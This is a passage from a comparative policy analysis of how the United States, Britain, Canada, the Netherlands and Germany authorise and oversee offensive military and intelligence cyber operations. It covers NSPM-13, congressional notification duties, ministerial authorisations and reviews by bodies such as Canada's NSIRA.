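Section 503 of the National Security Act had been an obstacle to military cyber operations, and a presidential memorandum cannot override a statute. The section defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the US government's role being apparent or publicly acknowledged. The president must approve it in a written "finding" that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. A finding cannot authorise an action that has already happened or one that violates the Constitution or a statute. The president must normally report the finding to the intelligence committees of both houses before the action starts. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only eight congressional leaders, and a president who gives no prior notice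 must explain why afterwards.

The definition excludes "traditional" military activities. When Congress wrote it in 1991, lawmakers explained that this meant operations under a military commander, connected with hostilities that were under way or that the government was already planning for, in which the US role in the overall operation would be acknowledged. A secret bombing raid on the eve of a declared war fits that description easily, but a secret attack on a Russian server in peacetime does not, and lawyers in different agencies disagreed about whether such an attack required a finding. The lawmakers who negotiated the final text of the 2019 defence act wrote that this uncertainty had made it hard for the Pentagon to get missions approved, and that they saw no good reason to treat cyberspace differently from air, land, sea or space.

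Section 1632 of that act, which Trump signed two days before the reported date of NSPM-13, settled that clandestine military operations in cyberspace count as traditional military activities under the covert-action law. The section, now at 10 U.S.C. 394, covers operations in support of an approved military plan, operations to deter or defend against cyberattacks, and support for information operations. It also affirms that the military may act in cyberspace short of hostilities and in places where there are none.

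Section 1632 covers more than the word "clandestine" suggests. In military usage, a clandestine operation hides the operation itself, while a covert one hides who is behind it. But Section 1632 defines a clandestine cyber operation as one that the government intends not to be "apparent or acknowledged publicly", almost the same wording as the covert-action law. An attack that would need a finding and advance notice if the CIA carried it out may therefore need neither if Cyber Command does. The law requires the operation to be "appropriately authorized" but lets the executive branch decide who can authorize it.

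Even under a finding, the president may not review each operation. Yahoo News reported in 2020 that Trump had signed a finding in 2018 that let the CIA choose and carry out many cyberattacks without White House approval for each.

### What Congress hears, and when

Congress removed the requirement for a presidential finding but imposed reporting duties. Two sections it had passed in 2017, now 10 U.S.C. 395 and 396, require the Pentagon to notify the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses. The table compares these duties with the covert-action rules.

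| Activity | What officials must tell Congress | When |
|---|---|---|
| Covert action (section 503) | The president's written finding, to the intelligence committees | Normally before it starts |
| Sensitive military cyber operation (section 395) | Written notice to the defence committees | Within 48 hours after the operation |
| Use of an approved cyber weapon (section 396) | Written notice to the defence committees | Within 48 hours after use |
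| Legal reviews of cyber weapons (section 396) | The combined results, to the defence committees | Every quarter |
| Military cyber operations generally (section 394) | A briefing to the defence committees | Every quarter |

A "sensitive" operation is one by the armed forces that aims to affect a foreign country or terrorist group with which the United States is not in publicly acknowledged hostilities. Since Congress narrowed the definition in 2019, the operation must also carry a medium or high rating for collateral effects, for intelligence gain or loss, for the probability of political retaliation, or for the probability of detection when the military intends to stay hidden. The defense secretary may add other cases.

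Cyber Command and its partners produce these ratings when they plan a mission. The papers for Glowing Symphony drew on the same kinds of assessment. If planners rate every risk as low, the 48-hour duty does not apply, and the committees learn of the operation from the next quarterly briefing. The 2012 directive had a similar weakness because it let agency heads judge whether an operation was serious enough to go to the president.

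Section 395 would probably not have required notice of Glowing Symphony, although Cyber Command called it the most complex offensive operation the command had conducted. The United States was openly at war with ISIL, so the operation would not have met the section's definition even if its effects had reached servers in allied countries. Section 396 might still have required notice if the military had used a tool it classed as a weapon.

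Even a prompt notice comes too late to stop the operation it describes. Committee members can question officials, write new conditions into law or cut the budget, but these steps only affect later operations. Members must also keep the notices secret, so they cannot easily take a complaint to the public. Even so, the rules are more demanding than quarterly briefings alone, and some people propose similar duties for military AI.

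### What the lawyers check

Military lawyers examine a cyber weapon twice, in effect: once as a tool and again as part of a particular operation.

Reviewers of the tool determine whether the law of war prohibits the tool itself. Pentagon directives require each military department to review weapons before acquiring them. According to the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, reviewers ask whether the weapon's intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether a specific rule bans that class of weapon. For most malware, the hardest question is whether it is inherently indiscriminate. A program that wipes one chosen server can be aimed at a military objective, but self-spreading code that damages every machine it reaches may fail the test because nobody can direct it.

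Under the manual, not all cyber capabilities are weapons, and the military departments decide which ones need review. Tools that only gain access or copy data may therefore not be reviewed. The departments' decisions also determine what Congress sees, because section 396 covers capabilities intended for use as weapons. For these, the committees receive combined results, and the statute does not require the Pentagon to send them the reasoning behind any one review.

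Lawyers reviewing an operation must establish that someone with the necessary authority has approved it and that it is a military activity under American law. If the law of war applies, they check that the target is a military objective and that the expected harm to civilians would not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Outside war, they ask whether the operation amounts to a use of force or an unlawful intervention in another state's affairs. All of these questions are harder when the target is a server, because an armed group may rent space on a machine that also hosts a hospital's website, and the machine may be in a neutral country.

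The Pentagon's legal view gives its operators considerable freedom to conduct cyber operations on another state's territory without its consent. In the March 2020 speech in which he described NSPM-13, the Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, said that states' practice was not consistent enough to show that international law generally forbids such operations if they stay below the level of force or prohibited intervention. Obama's directive had required consent as policy in many such cases. If the law does not require consent, a president can drop that requirement by changing the policy.

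The visible legal record for Glowing Symphony is little more than a one-line note that the lawyers had no objection. The note appears in U.S. Cyber Command's *Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, a briefing used to request approval for the campaign's next steps. Lawyers may have written a long analysis elsewhere, but the commander would not have learned from the briefing how close the legal question was or what facts their answer depended on.

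### Revision in 2022 and the strategies of 2026

The Biden administration reviewed NSPM-13 and considered giving other departments more say. SC Media's *Reduced DOD cyber oversight criticized* describes a proposal to let the State Department take part in decisions. Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman who co-chaired the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to study cyber policy, objected that adding input from other agencies during an operation would undermine national security. In WisPolitics' *U.S. Rep. Gallagher* (2022), he urged Biden to leave the memorandum unchanged because he considered the speed it allowed essential to deterring adversaries such as Russia.

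Gallagher seems to have won most of the argument. Press reports in November 2022 said that Biden was about to approve a revised version that kept most of the Pentagon's authority but gave the State Department a somewhat larger role when an operation touched third countries. That role addresses the problem of allied servers that troubled officials in 2016. The revised text is also secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the State Department can stop an operation or only comment on it.

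Trump's second administration has gone further in public. Its seven-page national cyber strategy, released on 6 March 2026, promises not to "tinker at the edges", according to Washington Technology's *Trump’s new cyber strategy details more offensive response to cyber threats* (2026). It commits the government to disrupting threats before they reach American networks and to using all its offensive and defensive tools. The Strategist's *Washington’s 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations* argues that the strategy makes cyberattacks a routine part of statecraft, but stresses that US policy had been moving that way since 2018.

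The short public strategy does not amend the classified approval rule. General Rudd told senators in written testimony in June 2026 that the strategy "affords additional operational latitude", but he did not explain who had gained the power to approve what. Officials may now read the existing limits more generously, or the president may have changed them in an unpublished document. NSPM-13 still seems to be the model for approvals, since *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley, compares a newer presidential order with the review process that NSPM-13 established.

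The Pentagon was preparing its own strategy, its first overall cyber framework since 2023. In early September 2026, Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* described three expected priorities: building cyber operations into every kind of military campaign, gaining an advantage over adversaries, and reorganising the cyber forces. Planners would consider disrupting an enemy's computers alongside airstrikes from the start. This would change approvals indirectly, because a cyberattack that forms part of a larger military plan can share that plan's approval instead of needing its own. Under the 2012 directive, commanders could already use cyber effects specified in a military action that the president had approved and agencies had coordinated.

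### What faster approval has bought

Supporters of delegation can point to more operations. The Washington Post reported that on the day of the 2018 midterm elections, Cyber Command cut the internet access of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company behind much of the online interference in the 2016 election. General Nakasone later told senators that the command had conducted more than two dozen operations to counter foreign threats to the 2020 elections. C4ISRNET's *What new documents reveal about Cyber Command’s biggest operation* contrasts the restrictive rules of 2016 with a later process that one general said leans toward action.

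It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the memorandum. Cyber Command's operational teams reached full capability in May 2018, three months before Trump signed it, and section 1632 removed the legal doubt the month he signed it. Operations would probably have increased even under a slower approval process. The deterrent effect that Gallagher claimed is even harder to see. Rudd testified in 2026 that Chinese operators were still trying to get into American critical infrastructure so that they could attack it in a crisis. They might have done more without the threat of an American response, but the public record isn't enough to check.

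Approval may no longer be the main limit on the number of operations, because commanders already ask for more than the force can run. Katie Sutton dates the military's present authority to 2018, and Otto reports that eight years later her single priority is to build more capabilities. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short* casts doubt on whether the command can support a war and step up separate campaigns at the same time. Speeding up approval further would therefore add few operations. A delegated system also leaves the Pentagon much of the choice about which requests to fulfill.

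The strongest evidence against the 2018 arrangement concerns its secrecy. Congress waited more than 17 months to see NSPM-13, even though members of both parties on the House Armed Services Committee had asked for it. In December 2019, lawmakers wrote a demand for it into a defence act. During the wait, the committees that received notices of sensitive operations did not know the rules under which officials had approved them, so they could not judge whether the person who ordered an operation had stayed within the president's limits.

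After reading the memorandum, Jim Langevin, a Democrat who sat on the committee and on the Solarium commission, was more confident that it contained the necessary checks. His reaction counts in favour of the rules, but it also weakens the case for having hidden them, since the administration lost nothing obvious by showing the text to members who already handled classified notices. In 2016 Carter was frustrated by agencies that knew too much about a plan and could obstruct it. Telling Congress the rules in advance would not have let it obstruct individual missions.

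The public has even less information. After the January 2026 operation to capture Maduro, Trump and others attributed power cuts in Venezuela to a cyberattack. Experts told CyberScoop that cyber operations may have played a part, but that the visible physical attacks could have caused the outages on their own. The defence committees may know from a notice or briefing what caused the outages, but voters, Venezuelans and allied governments have only the claims of officials who had reason to advertise the new weapon.

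In August 2026 Trump extended approved hacking to vetted private companies. His memorandum lets them spy on foreign criminal groups and disrupt or destroy their systems, under a programme run by executive directors from the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump memo lets vetted US firms run offensive cyber operations abroad* (2026). The companies need written government approval before they disrupt anything, according to Wiley's note. Defense One reports questions about how the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments will avoid interfering with one another's operations, the problem that had delayed Glowing Symphony. Section 395 applies only to operations by the armed forces, so its 48-hour notice would not cover attacks by these companies.

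## The United Kingdom and Canada: ministers authorise and outside bodies review

In the United States, the president has delegated much of the power to approve cyberattacks to the defense secretary, and congressional committees usually hear of an operation afterwards. Britain and Canada rely more on ministers, who sign an authorisation before an operation starts, and permanent bodies outside the chain of command can examine the files later. One authorisation may cover a whole class of operations, so the control it gives depends on how precisely it describes them. Canada's review agency has published detailed findings on this question, while its British counterparts have published much less about offensive operations.

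### Britain's joint force

The National Cyber Force (NCF) started in 2020 and grew out of the National Offensive Cyber Programme. Its staff come from GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence and the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6). Once the force reaches its planned size, the ministry and the intelligence agencies will each supply about half of the staff. Unlike the American pairing of Cyber Command with the NSA, the NCF is a single organisation.

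The British government first explained the thinking behind its cyber operations on 4 April 2023, according to RUSI's *Evaluating the National Cyber Force's 'Responsible Cyber Power in Practice'*, a collection of expert reactions from a London defence think tank. That explanation, the National Cyber Force's *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023), describes a unit that runs operations every day against hostile states, terrorists and criminals. The unit also supports military operations, for instance by disrupting malware that could affect the armed forces' readiness, and removes child sexual abuse images from public websites.

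The NCF often prefers interference to destruction. An adversary can quickly replace some systems that stop working, so the NCF finds it can achieve more by making them unreliable over time. The owner may then lose confidence in the data or the technology. The NCF calls this the "doctrine of cognitive effect", and it sometimes works best if the victim never suspects an attack. The NCF generally does not acknowledge its operations, so the public cannot judge them individually, and oversight depends more on the ministers who approve them and the bodies that inspect them.

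The NCF also develops reusable "blocks of capability" that its operators adapt as little as possible, because threats often appear too suddenly for it to build a new tool for each target. A lawyer who approves such a block cannot foresee everything it will be used against, so the later check on each operation has to cover more. In this respect, the force's tools resemble military AI more than most malware does.

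### Whose signature a British operation needs

NCF operations must fall within GCHQ's statutory functions, even when military staff carry them out. Those functions serve national security, the country's economic wellbeing, and the prevention or detection of serious crime. The force names the Intelligence Services Act 1994 and the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 among the laws it works under, but has not published which it uses for which kind of operation. The statutes suggest the following division.

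| Activity | Legal basis | Who approves it | Does a judicial commissioner approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting equipment abroad | Intelligence Services Act, section 7 | A secretary of state, for GCHQ normally the foreign secretary | No |
| Hacking a computer to obtain information, with a link to the British Islands | Investigatory Powers Act, equipment interference warrant | A secretary of state | Yes, normally before the warrant takes effect |
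| Attacking an enemy in armed conflict | Military authority under the royal prerogative, the government's inherent power to use the armed forces | The defence secretary and the chain of command | No |

Section 7 protects British officials from liability in Britain for acts abroad that would otherwise break the law. It also covers someone in England who interferes with equipment overseas. The minister must be satisfied that the acts are necessary for the agency's work and that their likely consequences are reasonable. An authorisation lasts up to six months and can cover one act, one operation or a category of acts.

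Judicial commissioners, who are serving or former senior judges, review a minister's decision to issue an equipment interference warrant, but the purpose of such a warrant is to obtain information. If the NCF wanted to map a ransomware gang's server and then wipe it, a commissioner would probably have to approve the mapping, while the wiping could go ahead on a minister's signature alone. This makes sense as a way to protect privacy, but it puts less scrutiny on the riskier step, since the wiping is more likely to disrupt bystanders or provoke a foreign government.

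The boundary between intelligence law and military authority is less clear. The NCF notes that the law of armed conflict also applies in war, but does not explain when an operation would rest on the prerogative instead of a section 7 authorisation. The legal basis affects who approves an operation and what the inspectors can examine.

### Who checks the British force afterwards

The foreign and defence secretaries are jointly accountable for the NCF, which responds to priorities set by the National Security Council, a committee of senior ministers. A dispute between intelligence and military priorities can therefore reach two ministers from different departments, though the government has not published how they settle such disputes. Joint accountability also allows each minister to blame the other. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee complained in its 2020 report on Russia that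 the government had spread responsibility for cyber matters across too many ministers. The NCF, announced a few months later, brought the offensive work together but kept two ministers in charge.

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the judicial commissioners, reviews the use of the statutory powers, including those that no judge approves in advance. This review depends on good records. In 2015 the parliamentary committee found that the agencies did not all keep detailed records of what they did abroad under section 7 authorisations for whole categories of acts, and called this unacceptable. The finding predates the NCF and concerned intelligence gathering, but the risk is the same for cyberattacks. When a minister approves a whole category of acts, only the agency's own records show what it did.

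The committee's powers are narrower than the NCF's phrase "Parliamentary scrutiny" suggests. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, it can normally examine an operation only if the operation has ended and is of significant national interest, unless the prime minister asks it to or the agency volunteers the information. The NCF runs long campaigns made up of many small operations, so it may be hard to tell when an operation has ended. People can also complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a specialist court, but victims who don't know about a covert operation have little reason to do so.

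The NCF considers British governance of cyber operations "one of the strongest in the world". The British system has several layers of control, but the claim is hard to check because none of the outside bodies has published a study of the force's operations comparable to the Canadian reviews.

The armed forces have since added a Cyber and Electromagnetic Command, provided for in the Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, to lead the military's cyber defence and coordinate its offensive work with the NCF. That September its parent headquarters, Strategic Command, became Cyber and Specialist Operations Command. The government also promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027, which would use AI and other software to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. The NCF remains within GCHQ's legal framework, but these changes give commanders a stronger voice in requesting cyberattacks, and more of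 those requests may come from software that proposes targets faster than ministers can consider them.

### What Canada's act permits and forbids

Canada gave its offensive cyber powers to a civilian agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which is the country's signals intelligence service. The CSE Act received royal assent in June 2019. According to *Key Cyber Defence Players, Authorities and Activities*, a report by NSICOP, a committee of parliamentarians, the act gives CSE five tasks: foreign intelligence, cybersecurity, defensive cyber operations, active cyber operations, and technical help to other departments.

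A defensive operation stops or impedes a foreign threat to federal networks, or to other systems that the defence minister has designated as important. An active operation may degrade, disrupt, influence or interfere with the capabilities or intentions of a foreign person, state or group, where these relate to international affairs, defence or security. For example, CSE might disable the devices that a terrorist network uses to plan attacks.

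The defence minister authorises both active and defensive operations. The foreign minister must request or consent to the authorisation of an active operation, but for a defensive one the defence minister only has to consult the foreign minister. Before signing, the defence minister must conclude that the activities are reasonable and proportionate and that CSE could not reasonably achieve the objective by other means. CSE may then act despite any other Canadian statute or the law of any foreign state.

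The act also sets limits that a minister cannot waive. In these operations CSE may not:

- direct its activities at Canadians, anyone in Canada or infrastructure in Canada
- infringe the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms
- cause death or bodily harm, intentionally or by criminal negligence
- wilfully try to obstruct, pervert or defeat the course of justice or democracy.

The ban on causing death applies to operations under CSE's own authorisations. When CSE helps the armed forces with a military mission, it works under their legal authority and limits instead. Canada can therefore use CSE's technical staff in a lethal operation, but only to assist the armed forces, which already have the authority to kill.

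The Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, must approve CSE's authorisations to collect foreign intelligence and do cybersecurity work, but does not approve active or defensive operations. CSE points out that the commissioner still examines how it collects and uses information to support those operations, because the intelligence authorisations cover this. In Canada, much as in Britain, a judge checks the collection of information and ministers alone approve attacks.

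The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) reviews the whole process afterwards. It is independent of CSE and, unlike its predecessors, can follow an activity from one department to another.

### What the ministers had signed

NSIRA first examined how the government planned and approved cyber operations, in *Communications Security Establishment’s Governance of Active and Defensive Cyber Operations*. Reviewers read the earliest ministerial authorisations, CSE's applications for them, letters from the foreign minister, and correspondence between CSE and Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry. The review period ended on 24 August 2020, when those authorisations expired.

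The government had issued one authorisation for active operations and one for defensive operations, and neither was limited to a particular operation. They listed permitted classes of activity, such as interfering with parts of the "global information infrastructure", which broadly means the world's communications and computer networks. NSIRA observed that nearly anything done in cyberspace could fit that description. The authorisations typically identified the target only as a "foreign actor". Global Affairs had wanted a narrower focus during early drafting, but the final text did not include it.

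CSE's applications were more informative because they described techniques and gave examples. But CSE presented the list as incomplete, and only the authorisation has legal force. During the drafting, officials noted that one kind of activity "raises difficult questions". The final authorisation allowed that activity as part of a broader class, and NSIRA thought the wording did not tell the minister enough about what CSE could do. In the letter of consent, the foreign minister nevertheless cited the "carefully defined" classes as a reason for reassurance.

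CSE agreed to define activities more precisely, but maintained that the defence minister had always received enough detail. In its reply, which NSIRA published, it offered to put information from briefings and presentations into the written applications. The minister may well have known more than the documents show, but a briefing does not limit what an agency may do, and reviewers cannot easily compare an operation with what officials said in a meeting.

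NSIRA found a similar problem inside CSE. Groups of directors and more senior managers approved the operational plans, but lower-level managers approved a later document that sometimes contained relevant details missing from the plans. NSIRA recommended that CSE include all the relevant information in both the plans and the material for Global Affairs. CSE refused, saying that Global Affairs was satisfied with what it received and could ask for more.

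Global Affairs is consulted on each operation and has five business days to assess its foreign policy risk, but it does not approve the operation. According to NSIRA, the authorisations gave too much weight to the technical risk that someone would trace an attack, and too little to the attack's possible effect on Canada's foreign relations. An operation may harm an ally's network even if nobody traces it to Canada. The authorisations also left CSE to decide how to meet the conditions on risk and to report on its own compliance.

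The distinction between defensive and active operations was also unclear. CSE can start a defensive operation before an attacker has breached a Canadian system, and CSE and Global Affairs acknowledged in discussions that such an operation could resemble an active one. If CSE called the operation defensive, it would not need the foreign minister's consent. NSIRA asked for a threshold to separate the two types.

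CSE and Global Affairs rejected the request, replying that the act does not provide for "pre-emptive" defensive operations and that CSE does not conduct them. A defensive operation requires a credible threat to a protected system. If a threat exists but is not yet directed at such a system, CSE can consider an active operation instead. This rule is usable, but the agency that wants to act also judges when a threat has become credible. NSIRA had not found that CSE misclassified an operation, so its concern was the potential for abuse or error.

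The two departments also had no formal way to check active operations against the wider government's priorities, although Cabinet sets priorities for CSE's intelligence collection. Early on, Global Affairs officials had worried that CSE could decide on its own to carry out certain operations. NSIRA recommended a framework for consulting the prime minister's national security adviser and other departments. CSE and Global Affairs agreed in principle, but argued that they could already consult through existing committees.

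### What the second review found in the operations

NSIRA then examined the operations themselves. It considered every active and defensive operation that CSE had planned or conducted before 30 July 2021 and studied a sample in more depth, according to NSIRA's *National Security and Intelligence Review Agency Annual Report 2022*. NSIRA's *Review of Communications Security Establishment (CSE)’s Active and Defensive Cyber Operations* reports four detailed case studies. For one active operation, reviewers also inspected some of the technical elements so they did not have to rely entirely on CSE's description.

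NSIRA judged all the operations lawful. It also found that Global Affairs had improved its assessments of foreign policy risk and international law since the first review, and that CSE had changed its planning in ways that reflected earlier criticism. But CSE's applications still left out available information that the defence minister needed to judge whether the activities were reasonable, proportionate and necessary. NSIRA recommended that CSE abandon "generic" applications and submit one for each operation.

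CSE and Global Affairs refused. In the full reply, CSE objected to the word "generic" because the authorisations were built around objectives for countering well-defined threats. It wanted the flexibility to act before it knew who the attacker would be or where. Officials had added detail to the 2021 application and more in 2022, and would apply separately for anything that did not fit. The number of active authorisations issued each year rose from one in 2020 to two in 2021 and three in 2022.

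CSE's argument is strong for a ransomware gang that appears without warning mid-year, but weaker for a planned campaign against a known target. CSE told NSIRA that gathering intelligence and developing capabilities make up most of the work behind an operation. If the preparation takes much longer than the attack, there should usually be time to write an application that names the target. The government could keep a broad authorisation for emergencies and require a separate one for operations it plans well in advance.

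The second refusal concerned technical expertise. NSIRA found that Global Affairs could not independently assess the risks of the techniques CSE used, and recommended that it acquire or borrow the ability to do so. The departments answered that each relied on the other's expertise, and that CSE would share information about a technique whenever it might affect the foreign policy assessment. But CSE decides when a technique might do so, and Global Affairs might not know what to ask. Foreign policy risk can depend heavily on technique, as with self-spreading code.

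NSIRA also found that CSE did not consistently consult the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), which investigates threats to the country, or the federal police, although they might be able to achieve the same result without a cyberattack. Those consultations matter because the minister cannot lawfully authorise an operation without concluding that no other reasonable means would work. CSE agreed to consult both, and agreed in principle that government lawyers should be involved at every stage, including just before an operation.

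### What review caught, and what stayed out of sight

Reviewers caught some problems because they could compare documents that ministers would rarely see side by side. The early authorisation for active operations prohibited collecting information, but CSE's internal policy let staff collect intelligence during a cyber operation if another authorisation covered it. A minister reading the first authorisation might have thought that an operation would only disrupt its target, when staff could also use it to collect intelligence. CSE responded to the first review by saying that its applications already described this accurately. The second review found that they had not done so in the period it examined. CSE then reported that it had dealt with the problem in its applications for 2022-23.

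The treatment of international law was similar. The authorisations stated that every activity would comply with it, but CSE and Global Affairs had no clear framework for testing this. Global Affairs had assessed the broad classes of activity when officials drafted the authorisations, so it later declared individual operations lawful without giving reasons. After NSIRA's criticism, the government reported that Global Affairs lawyers now document a legal assessment of each operation. Canada also published its view of how international law applies in cyberspace.

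Both corrections came too late to affect earlier operations. NSIRA can recommend changes but cannot impose them, and the government declined to give up broad authorisations after two reviews criticised them. NSIRA's findings still gave ministers and Parliament an independent account of the weaknesses, which they would not have got from CSE.

NSIRA's finding that the operations were lawful covers only what CSE showed it. NSIRA did not independently verify the information that CSE supplied for the first review. In the second review, it had significant trouble getting access and "could not be confident" that the information was complete.

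A further NSIRA review, of operational collaboration between CSE and CSIS, gave more reason for caution. It found that CSE had delayed its responses and challenged requests for access, though cooperation improved towards the end. When reviewers searched some CSE systems, some of the results did not match what the agency had told them. NSIRA also found that CSE had been slow to tell CSIS about a compliance incident in an active cyber operation that a CSIS measure was supporting. A compliance incident does not necessarily mean that anyone broke the law, but CSIS needed to know about it to judge its own part in the work.

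Inspecting an agency's systems directly is a better safeguard than relying on written answers, but it needs skilled staff. NSIRA submitted a technical assurance review of one CSE activity in February 2026, about four months after starting work, and published it in September. By comparison, its support work on a review took 16 months on average in 2024-25. But NSIRA plans for 85 staff in 2026-27 and expects spending cuts to remove about 12 posts by 2028-29. Its executive director warned that these constraints come as the technical side of intelligence work is growing quickly.

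Neither cyber review covered CSE's help to the armed forces, although NSIRA said it would examine such assistance later. The act's ban on causing death does not apply to these missions. The public sees less than the reviewers do, as NSIRA's published report has long redactions in the passages on targets and techniques. heise online's *Intelligence Report in Canada* describes CSE's annual report as a rare insight into the agency's operations.

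The National Cyber Force admits that it can often tell whether a piece of technology has stopped working, but finds it harder to measure whether the adversary is any less able to achieve its aims. A minister has to judge whether an operation is proportionate before it begins, and a reviewer may later examine whether that judgement was reasonable. If the force cannot establish what earlier operations achieved, both the minister and the reviewer must largely guess at the benefit when they weigh it against the risks.

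## The Netherlands and Germany: military cyber units kept apart from intelligence

The Netherlands and Germany made their armed forces responsible for cyberattacks and left most hacking for intelligence to separate services under separate laws. Military cyber units may attack only when political leaders treat the operation as a military deployment, which usually involves parliament too. This should give political leaders firm control, but it leaves the units with few ways into the networks they might have to attack.

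### A Dutch cyberattack counts as a deployment

The Dutch defence minister launched the Defence Cyber Command on 25 September 2014. It began inside the army and has reported directly to the Chief of Defence, the country's most senior officer, since July 2018. The constitution gives the government supreme authority over the armed forces, so ministers must decide on each use of the command, as they would for a warship. In *Nadere vragen inzake kabinetsreactie op het AIV-advies 'Hybride dreigingen en maatschappelijke weerbaarheid'*, the current defence minister, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (2026), told the Senate that the command could counter-attack only as a last resort, and that each case needed a government decision because what international law permits depends heavily on the circumstances.

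Article 100 of the Dutch constitution requires the government to inform parliament before it deploys forces to maintain or promote the international legal order. *Decision-Making and Parliamentary Control for International Military Cyber Operations* (Ducheine, Arnold and Pijpers, 2021) describes the usual steps. Ministers tell parliament that officials are studying a mission, take advice from the Chief of Defence and an assessment from the military intelligence service (MIVD), then explain their decision in a letter that the lower house normally debates. Scholars disagree over whether parliament has a right of consent or only a right to information, but the government usually secures parliament's backing. The government reports on current missions every May and evaluates each one when it ends. It voluntarily follows much the same steps for self-defence and the protection of other vital interests.

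This procedure fits cyber operations imperfectly because it was designed for units that use armed force or risk exposure to it. Ducheine and colleagues find it less clear whether Article 100 applies when the operators never leave the Netherlands. A small group of ministers, including the prime minister and the ministers of defence and foreign affairs, can also secretly approve operations with high political and military risks and decide when and how to tell parliament. They may brief party leaders beforehand or send a short description afterwards. The three scholars, who have all worked for the Dutch defence organisation, suspect that some cyber operations will be approved this way. Ministers would still control the attack, but parliament might learn little more than American committees do from a notice after the event.

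### Services that may hack but not fight

The civilian intelligence service (AIVD) and the MIVD hack under the Intelligence and Security Services Act of 2017. A minister must first give permission. The TIB, a board of mostly former judges, then checks whether that permission is lawful, and the services cannot go ahead if the TIB finds it unlawful. Another body, the CTIVD, reviews what the services do and has its own access to their systems.

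The two services' shared signals and cyber unit dates from 2014. *The Dutch Defense Cyber Command* (cyberwar.nl, 2014) put the unit's planned size at 350 people, mostly from the two services, which then employed about 2,300 people in total. The unit gained access to a Russian hacking group's networks that same year.

Article 73 of the 2017 act also lets the services disrupt hostile cyber operations, according to a 2024 defence ministry letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. For example, they may take servers offline that an attacker is using for spying or sabotage. Yeşilgöz-Zegerius told senators that such action must be necessary and proportionate and used only when milder means would not work, and that the CTIVD can check whether it was lawful. She did not mention the TIB. If the TIB approves only the intrusion, the Dutch system has the same gap as the British and Canadian ones, where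 judges check the collection of information but not the damage that follows.

The intelligence services, however, have no mandate to fight a war. The cyber command may attack once the government has decided to, but it has no standing access to targets. The services cannot simply hand over their access because, according to two anonymous MIVD employees, login details and control servers are often of little use to someone who lacks the hackers' informal knowledge of the target.

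### Joint teams and new laws

In its 2018 cyber strategy, the defence ministry tried to solve this problem with cyber mission teams, which combine staff from the command and the MIVD. In peacetime the members work under the intelligence act, with its approvals and reviews, but they move under the Chief of Defence when the government deploys the armed forces. *All about access* (2022), written by anonymous MIVD insiders for *Militaire Spectator*, presents this closer cooperation as a lesson from more than a decade of cyber operations.

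The teams give soldiers a lawful way to practise on real networks, but they make the command somewhat less independent. In a 2024 debate in the Tweede Kamer, an MP asked how the Chief of Defence would keep control of the command's options as its staff worked more and more alongside the MIVD. The problem remained in January 2026. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2026), Van Lanschot, a Christian Democrat, complained that about ten years after the command's founding, the law still prevented it from running operations on its own. Ruben Brekelmans, then defence minister, said that the command increasingly worked under the intelligence act.

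In October 2025 the Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de minister en staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2025) announced a "permanent proactive" effort to push back against opponents in the grey zone between war and peace. The ministry's strategy describes the MIVD's part in military cyber operations as indispensable. An MP for the right-wing Forum for Democracy asked who would stop this constant activity from escalating without a political decision. Brekelmans answered that the new approach meant spotting threats earlier, sometimes taking up positions in advance, and training for attacks, but that a cyberattack with a large effect would still need the usual parliamentary decision-making. His answer leaves smaller acts of disruption with the services, which account for them to a closed parliamentary committee.

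Parliament has changed the law for the intelligence services more than for the cyber command. A temporary act, in force since July 2024, covers investigations of states with offensive cyber programmes. It moves some checks from the TIB, which judges requests in advance, to the CTIVD, which can follow an operation while it is under way. In those cases, the CTIVD can order the services to stop at once and destroy the data they collected. Canada's review agency lacks this power. The CTIVD's new role also requires more staff, and in 2022 the government allotted it ten extra posts, when it had about 20 people.

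The command is counting on a defence readiness bill, which the cabinet had approved by early June 2026, according to Blik op nieuws' *Wet op de Defensiegereedheid naar de Tweede Kamer*. The lower house was still considering it in September, when the Ministerie van Defensie's *Reactie op verzoek commissie over de Wet op de defensiegereedheid* (2026) answered objections from peace groups and a students' union. In their 2025 letter, the ministers said the bill would provide the room needed for cyber tasks. In January, Brekelmans described a narrower bill that would mainly let the armed forces use more information from open sources, and he warned that it would not solve everything. Open-source information can help a commander choose a target, but it does not provide access to the target's network.

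### Germany's service and the Bundestag's vote

The German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, brought their computer, signals reconnaissance and electronic warfare units together in the Cyber and Information Domain Service in 2017. Attacking networks is a small part of its work. The specialists who do this came from an older group, Computer Network Operations (CNO), which belonged to the Bundeswehr's reconnaissance command. The group's task was to attack and destroy enemy targets above the threshold of armed conflict, according to *Kampf in der fünften Dimension*, an article on the news site netzpolitik.org. The interior ministry leads on cyber defence outside the armed forces, and the Bundeswehr takes part only in certain cases, according to parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2022).

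Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that armed deployments abroad need the consent of the Bundestag, the federal parliament. A 2005 statute requires the government to submit a request that states the mission's purpose, area, duration, cost and maximum number of soldiers. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but not amend it, and it can recall the troops later. The government may act first and seek consent afterwards in an emergency, or to rescue people whose lives a public debate would endanger. This is a stronger parliamentary check than the Dutch one, because the Bundestag has to vote.

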